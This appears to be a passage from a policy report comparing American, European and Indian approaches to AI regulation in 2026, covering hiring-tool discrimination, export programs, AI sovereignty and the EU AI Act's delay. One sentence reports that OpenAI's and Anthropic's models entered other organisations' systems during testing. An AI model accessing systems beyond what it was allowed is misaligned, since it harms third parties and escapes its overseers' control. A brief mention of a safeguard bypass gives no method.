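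These laws apply whether a manager or a computer makes the decision. An employer that set the tool to reject women would break Title VII, which also covers unintended discrimination, known as disparate impact. If a hiring practice looks neutral but screens out more people from one group, the employer has to show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of disparate impact. The employer could not defend itself just by showing that nobody intended the result.

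This is a good example of what Kratsios meant by certainty. Employers have been subject to these laws for decades, and courts have worked out much of what they mean. A vendor whose tool treats applicants fairly does not have to prove it to a regulator before making its first sale.

No general federal law requires employers to tell applicants that software ranked them. A woman who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to suspect it, and she can't easily find out how it treated the other 399 applicants. Courts also disagree about whether rejected applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age.

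The vendor's liability is less certain than the employer's. The three laws were written for employers, employment agencies and unions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant's lawsuit proceed against Workday, a company that makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its tools. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a vendor that makes false claims about its product, but the Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations from the Biden years to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

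In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but the government is less likely to help them. This weakens the American case for relying on existing law, because the administration making it has cut back that law's enforcement.

State and local rules fill some of the gaps. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of many automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. But protection depends on where the job is, and the administration wants federal law to override many state AI laws.

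European applicants also have laws against discrimination. The AI Act will add checks that vendors must carry out before anyone loses a job to a faulty ranking. The American approach costs careful vendors less but relies more on rejected applicants to find bad tools.

### The offer that came with the advice

Kratsios was also in New Delhi to promote the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department program through which the government helps groups of companies sell the American AI stack abroad. The Action Plan justified the program on the grounds that if the United States did not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries would turn to its rivals.

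The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what Kratsios added to the programme that day. Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package offered to that country, to reassure governments that buying American will not destroy their own industry. For countries that cannot afford the technology, the Treasury is launching a fund at the World Bank, and several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, have new financing programmes. The U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps, will send technical volunteers to countries short of skills to help them use AI in public services. NIST will help develop standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

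American companies have shown plenty of interest in the US AI export program. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they did not have enough staff. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported that in November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. By then it had renamed the program the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

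These figures measure how many companies want to sell, and are weak evidence of how many governments want to buy. The chosen groups get help with marketing but no contracts. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the scheme could approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. If so, the offer adds less to what countries can already buy than the speech implied.

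A second route into the programme, due to open on 30 November, may suit cautious buyers better. It is for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, and they only have to supply the parts that the deal needs. A country could then buy American chips through the programme without taking American models.

### The commercial interest

American companies stand to gain if other countries take the advice. When US officials promoted the Carolina Principles to G20 ministers in September, Reuters noted that American goals largely matched the thinking of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American (published by Geo News as *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). These companies want less regulation around the world, or a chance to shape the rules. Government requirements could reduce their profits by slowing the release of new models or forcing changes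 to products.

Foreign markets matter a great deal to American AI companies. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. The administration also has a strategic interest in those markets. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that improving Chinese models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries within the American technology ecosystem.

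Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’* that the administration treats allies as customers instead of partners. They expected the strategy to backfire by pushing countries to look for other suppliers. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI governance based on human rights.

An argument with a commercial motive can still be right. Researchers can measure compliance costs and product delays in Europe, regardless of who complains about them.

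The companies' interest raises a puzzle about the American case. If strict rules protect incumbents, the incumbents should welcome them, yet Reuters found that they mostly want less regulation. One possible explanation is that a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more. Large companies may also oppose the rules they expect to bear themselves, such as the AI Act's model duties, but object less to rules that fall on others. Both explanations could be true, but the second would mean that the argument about incumbents doesn't apply to the model duties.

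An interested party is also likely to leave things out. Kratsios presented light regulation and American technology together, but a country can take one without the other, as Europeans do when they use American AI under the AI Act. Nothing in the White House's list of initiatives requires buyers to keep their own AI rules light, although the Action Plan requires export deals to meet US-approved security requirements and standards.

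### Whether buying American technology secures AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's control over the AI it depends on, and governments disagree about how much of that AI must be made domestically. Kratsios set the requirement low, defining sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" and calling complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. He told the audience that American companies could build the infrastructure and "it's yours".

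His point about self-sufficiency was well supported. In a Carnegie Endowment essay, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) also concluded that most countries cannot achieve full sovereignty. Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, warned that pursuing it can lead to protectionism and wasted public investment. A country that waited for its own advanced chips could go without useful AI for years.

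The difficulty is with the word "owning". A country can own some parts of the American stack but only rent others:

| What the country buys | What it controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in its own data centre | Who uses them and for what | US permission to buy more, and the maker's software updates |
| Cloud services from a US company | Where the data is stored | The company, and US law, which can require it to hand over data held abroad |
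| Access to a model that a US company runs | The applications built on it | The company and the US government, either of which can end access |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Its own copy, including any changes it makes | Chips to run it on, and the developer for newer versions |

Kratsios mentioned American open-source models as well as the infrastructure. Downloaded models support his claim most strongly, because nobody can easily take them back. But developers mostly run the most capable American models themselves, and customers can lose access to those overnight.

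On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to disable both models for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but thought the problem too minor to justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

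In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The interruption was temporary, and a later version, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available. But foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off without notice.

Some of Krishnan's Indian critics had warned of this in February. The investor Deepak Shenoy had feared that India would lose access if America turned against it. The order covered friendly countries along with everyone else, over a problem that had nothing to do with them. Shenoy was right to worry about losing access, but a good relationship with Washington would not have prevented the cut-off.

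Sridhar Vembu, the founder of Zoho, responded the next day that technology was "the ultimate weapon" and that globalisation was dead. But he did not want India to build its own frontier models. He said entering the field would cost more than $100 billion, according to NDTV, and that India could not get enough chips even if it found the money. He suggested that Indian organisations instead use smaller models, including Indian and Chinese open-source ones, according to Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...': Sridhar Vembu urges India to build sovereign AI* (2026).

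Vembu and Kratsios thus agree that India cannot build everything itself, but they differ over what it should do instead. Vembu would accept a less capable model if nobody could switch it off. That trade is sensible for many everyday uses, but less so for work that needs the best model available, such as finding security flaws in software. His suggestion should worry Washington, since the export programme exists partly to keep countries from turning to Chinese technology.

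Other Indian business leaders were less alarmed. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, argued for concentrating on applications, according to Outlook Business. Krishnan had proposed a similar role for Indian companies. This approach carries less risk if the applications can switch between models from different suppliers.

The evidence is weaker for Congress politician Pawan Khera's "puppet state" charge. A country can depend on a supplier without taking orders from it, and India still writes its own rules on data and AI. But a supplier that can withdraw an essential product has influence, even if it never threatens to do so.

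India asked for guarantees, and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that "we can't have abrupt cut-offs", according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). After meeting Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, Krishnan told reporters that the Americans had given an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

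The assurance is useful to India but limited. S. Krishnan, the Indian official who made it public, described it as "an understanding" and did not mention a written agreement. It also covers only technology that the United States has already provided. Krishnan said in the same remarks that the Americans were considering a review of new models before release, so India could keep the models it has but have to wait for new ones, or not get them at all.

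Chips are subject to similar decisions. In New Delhi, Kratsios took credit for the repeal of a Biden-era export rule that had put partners such as India in a "second tier". In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, because of concern that the chips could end up in hostile countries, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. India is not one of the five countries that now require licences. The limits may well be justified on security grounds, but they show that a country's access to chips can change with US policy.

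Joshi found the same dependence in India's main public AI programme. In early 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and American firms had supplied all of them. India has had more success with its own models. Sarvam, which the government supports, is building models for all 22 of India's national languages, and public services such as health care already use them. So American hardware has not stopped India from developing its own AI, and has probably helped.

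The United Arab Emirates is a harder test, because money was much less of an obstacle. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024. It first tried to work with both the United States and China, but in 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to it because of its ties to Chinese technology firms. The UAE then moved closer to American companies. Joshi concludes that this deepened its reliance on Washington and pushed it to align its security standards with America's. The UAE did gain some bargaining power by investing in American firms and hosting American supercomputers, but few developing countries have that option.

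Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can, spreads its purchases among partners and keeps control over how it uses the technology. One of her examples is a supercomputer that the UAE and India agreed on during the New Delhi summit. It will have Emirati funding and American chips, and it will be located in India under Indian data rules.

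## The European case for binding rules

European officials share one of Kratsios's main premises, that people will not use AI they do not trust. But they want to earn that trust with binding rules that apply across the EU and take effect before a risky product reaches the public. They also want special duties for the companies that build the most powerful models.

### What Macron and Virkkunen said in New Delhi

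Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spoke on 19 February, the day before Kratsios. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said that "some misinformed friends" were wrong about Europe, which was "not blindly focused on regulation". He called Europe a safe space for innovation and investment, and added that "safe spaces win in the long run".

The Future of Privacy Forum described Macron's speech as promoting the AI Act, but he doesn't name the Act in the transcript. The only specific protection he mentions in that passage is for citizens' data, which falls mainly under the GDPR. So he defended Europe's general approach, which listeners could take to include the Act.

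As evidence, Macron pointed to Europe's AI industry, citing the French model maker Mistral, which he said was worth €12 billion, and more than 1,100 French AI startups. These figures count against the idea that regulation has left Europe with no AI companies, but they don't show that the rules helped. Macron also told his Indian audience that no country had to be merely a market for foreign companies' models. Krishnan's Indian critics had raised the same worry about the American offer.

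Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, represented the EU. Her programme included a meeting with the United States, according to the Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), she also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration for the EU and launched both an office to help Indian technology workers move to Europe and a competition to develop large European models.

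Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) records the EU's statement to the other governments. Its speaker list names Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, but the Commission had announced that Virkkunen would attend that session, so the speaker was probably Virkkunen. She said Europe wanted to prove that democracies could "move fast and responsibly". She spent more time on investment than on the AI Act, and said the EU had set up 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that small firms and researchers can use for free.

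The EU therefore had an offer to promote, as the Americans did. It also has a commercial interest in the spread of its rules, because European companies already have to comply with the AI Act at home and would find it easier to sell in countries with similar laws.

### Trust and adoption

Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, made the argument about trust most directly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. He said there would be "no innovation in AI without adoption, and no adoption without trust in the technology", according to the official text, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He added that industry itself wanted trust.

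A buyer usually can't tell whether an AI system is safe by looking at it. An employer choosing between ten tools for ranking job applicants would need data and specialists to find out which ones treat women fairly. An employer that can't afford them may buy from the best-known company or not buy at all. A legal standard gives the employer another reason to trust a product, because every vendor must meet the same requirements and faces a fine for ignoring them.

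Binding rules could help small companies most. A large vendor can rely on its reputation, but a firm with 60 employees and no famous customers needs another way to show that its product is sound, and complying with the rules could be one. The American argument about incumbents includes such a firm's compliance costs but not the sales it might gain. Nobody can know whether those sales outweigh the costs for high-risk systems until the duties start.

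Officials outside the EU also said that adoption depends on trust. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told the leaders' plenary in New Delhi that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and Norway's digitalisation minister made a similar point there. But trust can come from sources other than a law like the AI Act. Kratsios wanted standards from NIST and updates to existing rules, and a company can earn trust with a warranty or an independent audit.

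How much the AI Act increases trust depends on enforcement. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products. If authorities rarely check those assessments, buyers will have little more reason to trust the CE mark than the vendor's advertising.

### One law for 27 countries

The EU speaker told the plenary that the Act had created "a single risk-based framework across 27 member states" and given companies legal certainty. On this view, companies would otherwise face 27 national laws with different definitions and deadlines. Matthias Diependaele, who leads the government of Flanders in Belgium, warned the same meeting that diverging standards would slow innovation and increase risks.

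Some invented figures show when one law is cheaper. Suppose the job tool company, which has a turnover of €10 million, would pay €200,000 a year to comply with the AI Act, while separate national laws would be simpler and cost €50,000 a year each. Complying in all 27 countries would then cost the company €1.35 million a year, or 13.5% of its turnover, compared with 2% under the AI Act. The two systems would cost the same for a company selling in four countries. A company selling only at home would pay four times as much under the AI Act.

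The advantage is also smaller if some countries would never have passed a law. A fair comparison sets the Act against the national laws Europe would otherwise have had, and nobody knows how many there would have been.

The Trump administration uses the same reasoning at home, where it wants a national rule book to override many state laws. The administration and the EU both think a large market should have one set of rules, but they disagree about how strict those rules should be. The argument gives countries outside the EU less reason to copy the Act. India's parliament, for example, can already pass one law for the whole country, so matching European rules would mainly help Indian companies that export to Europe.

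### Protection before harm occurs

Virkkunen defended the Act's treatment of high-risk systems in an interview at the summit, NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026). She said that most AI systems pose little or no risk, but those making decisions that "deeply affect people's lives" must meet strict standards and undergo testing before they enter the market. Viola similarly said that EU law intervenes only where the risk is too high or unacceptable, and protects health, safety and fundamental rights.

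The case for acting early is strongest when victims can't easily discover or repair the harm. An applicant who sues over a biased hiring tool and wins three years later may receive money, but has still lost three years of that career. AI can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale than one prejudiced manager could, because a faulty ranking tool can affect applicants to every employer that buys it.

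A lawsuit may eventually make a vendor fix a discriminatory AI tool, but European officials think people with a right to equal treatment shouldn't have to wait for that. This part of their case does not depend on the Act helping innovation, because someone who believes in that right could support the Act's checks even if they made AI somewhat more expensive.

The objection is that every vendor has to do the paperwork, even those whose products would never have harmed anyone. Checks before sale also miss problems that appear only in use, so the Act requires monitoring afterwards.

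Virkkunen made the Act sound stricter than it is. Her phrase "tested before entering the market" suggests outside testing, but in most of the listed areas providers assess their own systems. She also told NDTV that any AI-generated content would need a clear label from August, but the Act requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some other content.

### Duties for the makers of powerful models

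The EU held a session in New Delhi on its code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to the Act's binding duties for those models. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, said lawmakers did not want to write every detail of risk reduction into the law (Digital Watch transcript, *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026). He said they wanted a code so that developers, academics and civil society groups could work out rules that fitted the current technology.

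The law puts duties on model makers because their customers can't do the same work. A company that builds a job tool on another company's model doesn't know exactly what data went into the model and can't change how it was trained. Nor can it find out whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the law made only the companies using a model responsible, thousands of them would have a duty they couldn't fulfil.

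Some of the people at risk aren't customers. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered the systems of other organisations, which had no say in how the companies ran those tests. Sector-specific regulation would not easily have helped these organisations either, since no single sector regulator covers model developers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said at the session that the heads of leading AI companies would like to take more safety steps but feel unable to because of competition between companies and countries. Suppose two companies would each spend three more months on testing if the other did too. Neither wants to wait alone and lose customers, so both release early. A rule that binds both would let each do the extra testing without losing customers to the other.

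Such a rule works only if it covers the main competitors. The AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they can still race each other elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted cooperation that included China and a way for companies to slow down together before critical points, which the EU can't arrange alone.

Benifei agreed that public institutions had to lead on the gravest risks. He said businesses would not do it, "not because they are bad" but because it was not their role. He also wanted the AI Office to have the means to deal with very powerful companies as an equal. By September, the unit that evaluates frontier models had only 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

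The session's moderator suggested that other countries could sign up to the code's safety chapters. That is a much smaller request than copying the AI Act, and the American objections to paperwork for small firms hardly apply to it.

Paula Goldman, another panellist, said that organisations adopt AI slowly because they don't know how to trust it in their own setting, and that how to do so differs between medicine and customer service. Her point supports the European argument linking trust to adoption, but also the American preference for sector-specific rules.

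### Virkkunen's reply to the Americans in September

Virkkunen heard the American argument again at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles. Elon Musk told the meeting that new things in the EU were "generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. This describes the AI Act poorly, because the Act leaves most AI systems unregulated.

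Virkkunen did not think the contrast between Europe and America was "so like black and white". She told Axios that both sides have similar concerns, but that American safeguards often come from court cases and state laws. Europe has "regulation in advance", she said in remarks quoted by The Next Web. She also said the EU was working on a plan for testing models before release, an issue the US government was dealing with too.

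The Next Web compared her claim with a settlement in August between Meta and 51 attorneys general. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, at a cost of $12.19 billion over ten years. The settlement supports her description of how American rules develop, but it concerned social media, so it is weak evidence of whether the two systems will reach similar rules for AI.

Her argument also carries a risk for the European side. If America can get similar protection without an AI Act, other countries might conclude that they don't need one. Virkkunen therefore has to show that acting in advance is better. The main reason is that court cases usually begin after someone has been harmed. American companies may also find regulation in advance more predictable than a lawsuit that costs them billions. On the other hand, legislators have to guess which problems will occur, while a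 court deals with one that already has.

### Support from outside the EU

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opposed the American position on global governance more directly than the EU did. He told the summit's opening ceremony that AI's future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India's *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026). The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reported that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on 20 February and that Guterres said the same day that science-led governance was "not a brake on progress".

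Guterres used "science-led governance" to mean that governments should first agree on the facts. A new UN panel of 40 experts will assess the evidence on AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026) reports him saying that if countries then agree on how to test systems, a startup in New Delhi could expand abroad using the same benchmarks. Without that common basis, incompatible rules would raise costs and weaken safety.

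A government with light rules could accept this part of his argument, because shared tests do not require shared laws. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) reported that he also called for meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and credit. That call is closer to the EU AI Act, which puts many AI systems in those fields in its high-risk category.

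Guterres went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline, which the American position makes difficult.

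The next day, Guterres told the UN Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Kratsios had used nuclear power as an example of the harm too much caution can do. Aviation supports Guterres's argument better, because it has strict safety rules and billions of passengers. Many people still distrust nuclear power despite its strict rules, so accountability does not guarantee trust.

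Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticised the US delegation's aims before the summit had properly begun. They wrote that the United States was pursuing dominance and making other countries dependent, while the summit's theme was inclusive growth. Their organisation publishes an annual index of national AI policies, and they said that in five years no country had reversed its strategy more sharply than the United States had in the past year.

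They praised Trump's first administration for helping to establish the OECD AI Principles, which Rotenberg had helped draft, and for a 2020 order on responsible AI in federal agencies. But they complained that the United States had since left UNESCO, the UN body behind a widely adopted recommendation on AI ethics, and had weakened protections at home. Neither the OECD principles nor the UNESCO recommendation is binding, so their article gives more support to international cooperation than to a law like the AI Act.

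### What the postponement means

The biggest weakness in the European case is that the EU postponed much of its own law. In New Delhi, Virkkunen defended strict standards for high-risk systems after the Commission had already proposed delaying them. They will now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

One explanation for the delay is that the law was too burdensome. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reported that the delay followed complaints from industry that the rules could impede innovation. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mistral was Macron's best example of European success, so its support for a pause weakens his claim that the rules and the industry are easily compatible.

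Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, called that September for pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer. Macron had already promised at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "we will simplify". He said Europe needed to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to Eunews (2025).

Some European politicians made similar criticisms in New Delhi. In the session where the EU speaker praised the Act, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said she wanted to move away from the "micromanagement" in some European lawmaking. She didn't name the AI Act or propose abolishing it, but her view of European regulation was closer to Krishnan's than to Macron's.

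The Commission's explanation is that the timetable had failed. Virkkunen said in November 2025 that the technical standards were not ready, although companies needed them a year before the next stage, according to a Euronews report carried by Youboox. Without standards, a company would know that its system had to be accurate and secure but not how to show that it was. Enforcing the duties anyway would have punished companies for the EU's own delay. Virkkunen still defended the Act's basic design. In June 2026 she told Axios that it already covered AI agents and did not need an update for them.

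In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, called the planned Omnibus package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They were objecting to proposed changes to data protection as well as to the AI Act, not just to the delay.

In *EU values as a catalyst for European AI growth?*, the Austrian engineering association OVE took a position between the two camps. It welcomed simpler rules but called the weakening of the code for general-purpose models a mistake. It also answered the American claim that regulation protects incumbents, arguing that today's large platforms grew up with little regulation and that the result was a concentrated market that can stifle innovation.

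The missing standards are a good reason for a delay, but they don't explain everything in the amendment. Lawmakers also simplified the paperwork for smaller firms and put AI in machinery mainly under another law, which suggests they thought parts of the original Act were too burdensome. The campaigners also have a valid point, because most systems released before the new date can avoid the high-risk duties for as long as their design stays largely the same, so some people will lose protection permanently.

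The delay most weakens the argument that binding rules prevent harm. For at least 16 months longer than planned, Europeans who apply for jobs through automated tools will rely mainly on older laws, as Americans do. The delay also weakens the promise of legal certainty. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. The case for duties on model makers is largely unaffected, because the EU kept those duties on schedule.

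European leaders are still debating how to build an AI industry responsibly. They met in Dublin in November to discuss it with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). The Commission's explanation that the postponement was a matter of timing will look much stronger if the standards are ready and the high-risk duties start in December 2027, but a second postponement would be hard to explain the same way.

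## India's position, and how it moved during 2026

On 30 January 2026, seventeen days before the summit opened, a senior State Department official said the United States broadly supported India's light-touch approach to regulating AI. The official hoped the summit would inspire other countries to take the same approach, according to *India poised to be AI policy 'role model' at summit* (Whitford, 2026).

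India's choice of light AI regulation could help the American case, because a minister in another developing country might find it more persuasive than a speech from Washington. Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan had an industry to promote, so foreign governments had a reason to discount their advice. India buys much of its advanced AI technology from abroad and had chosen light regulation for its own reasons. But the choice was provisional from the start, and by October India's IT minister was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law.

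### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to SCC Online's *MeitY launches India’s AI Governance Guidance with ‘Do No Harm’ principle* (2025). The IANS report *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) wrongly dates the release to 2026. The mistake may come from the PIB's government summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published on 15 February, the day before the summit opened.

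Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake may already be breaking the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the criminal code. The committee wanted regulators to govern what people do with AI, not the underlying technology.

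It set out seven principles, which it called sutras:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

SCC Online also counts "Do No Harm" among the principles, but it is not on the committee's list. The third principle sounds closest to the US position. It means preferring responsible innovation to cautionary restraint when all else is equal, so it is a tie-breaker and not a reason for regulators to ignore a serious risk.

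The committee also found gaps in existing law. The IT Act protects "intermediaries", such as search engines, from liability for what other people post. That immunity, known as safe harbour, depends on the company not changing the content, so it probably doesn't cover an AI system that writes the content itself. AI that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wanted the government to review the law against sex-selective abortion.

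For most other risks, the committee preferred voluntary standards and commitments, some of which could become compulsory as the industry matured. It advised regulators not to require approvals or licences unless they considered it necessary. Its long-term plan included drafting new laws as new risks appeared.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said at an event in New Delhi on 20 January that India would regulate "only when necessary" and that regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would oversee AI in their own fields, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

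India did consider binding rules necessary for deepfakes. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, MeitY issued rules that require online platforms to label AI-generated content and to take down prohibited content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The EU's own labelling duties did not begin until August, so India, which US officials held up as a model of light regulation, was ahead of the EU on one of the subjects the AI Act covers.

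### Technical safeguards

The committee's most distinctive idea is the "techno-legal" approach, which means building a legal requirement into software so that the system enforces it. India already does this with some financial data under the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. When a lender wants to see a customer's bank records, the customer grants permission through a digital token. The system shares the data only as the token allows, so nobody has to check the lender's paperwork afterwards to find out whether the customer agreed.

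The committee discussed using a similar system for the personal data that developers use to train AI models. Regulators could then check which data went into a model and whether the people concerned had consented. This could cost companies less than producing extensive compliance documents, and it suits India, which already runs digital identity and payment systems for hundreds of millions of people.

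It also has limits, some of which the committee acknowledged. Privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and controlling the training data does little to control how people use the finished model. Software can enforce a consent rule because the answer is yes or no, but fairness is harder to automate because someone first has to decide what counts as fair.

### Which bodies do what

The committee did not propose a single AI regulator. It divided the work as follows:

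| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy across ministries and regulators |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law |
| MeitY | Leads on AI policy and promotes adoption |
| Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank and the telecoms regulator TRAI | Write and enforce rules in their own fields |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests systems, studies risks and drafts standards |
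| CERT-In, the national cybersecurity response team | Monitors and analyses cyber threats |
| Bureau of Indian Standards | Publishes technical standards |

By April 2026 the government had set up the coordinating group, under the longer name AI Governance and Economic Group. Sector regulators have also continued their part of the work, and on 30 October TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecoms, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026). A future AI law would therefore add to a growing set of sector rules.

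### The job applicant tool under Indian rules

The job tool company from the earlier examples would have little to do before launching its product in India. It would not need a conformity assessment or have to register the tool. The committee would encourage it to publish a transparency report, use software that detects bias and give applicants an easy way to complain, preferably in several languages. The company could also follow the telecoms ministry's engineering centre's voluntary standard for rating how fair an AI system is.

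If the tool discriminated, existing law would have to deal with it. The committee named four statutes that could apply to AI hiring tools:

- the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016
- the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019
- the Code on Wages, 2019, which bans sex discrimination in recruitment
- the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989

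The list is illustrative, but it contains no law on age or religion. The last statute is a criminal law against the abuse of historically oppressed groups, so it is poorly suited to a statistical pattern that nobody intended.

In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 30% of the men and 20% of the women. A rejected woman in India who found out about the tool could rely on the Code on Wages, but she might have to persuade a court that the Code covers unintended discrimination. India's Supreme Court recognized indirect discrimination in 2021, but the women in that case were army officers suing the state, so a private employer could argue that different rules apply.

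Data protection law should eventually help her find out how the employer used her information. India adopted its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the implementing rules are taking effect in stages until May 2027, although the ministry has hinted that it may speed them up, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law Policy 2026*.

The example also shows a gap in the sector-by-sector plan. The committee's list of responsible bodies includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, and ministries from agriculture to education. It includes neither the labour ministry nor an employment regulator, although the committee's own example of AI bias was a decision about someone's future employment. If a bank used the tool, the Reserve Bank might take an interest, but a textile company using it would have no obvious AI supervisor. The government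 could fix this by making the labour ministry responsible for such tools.

The vendor's costs are therefore about as low in India as in the United States. Rejected applicants in India have less settled law on unintended discrimination to rely on than those in the United States.

### The case for copying neither Brussels nor Washington

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, argued at the summit that India should build its own model. In a podcast interview summarised by American Bazaar, she compared America's market-driven model, China's state-driven model and Europe's rights-driven model.

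Bradford has reservations about the American model because it leaves too much of the governing to technology companies, which think about growth and not about democracy. She rejects the Chinese model because it involves censorship. She is more sympathetic to the European model, and argues that Europe trails the United States in technology because it has no digital single market, not because of regulation. A European company has to expand across 27 countries with different languages, tastes and regulators. She concludes that India can protect people's rights while also building the capital markets and digital infrastructure that new companies need.

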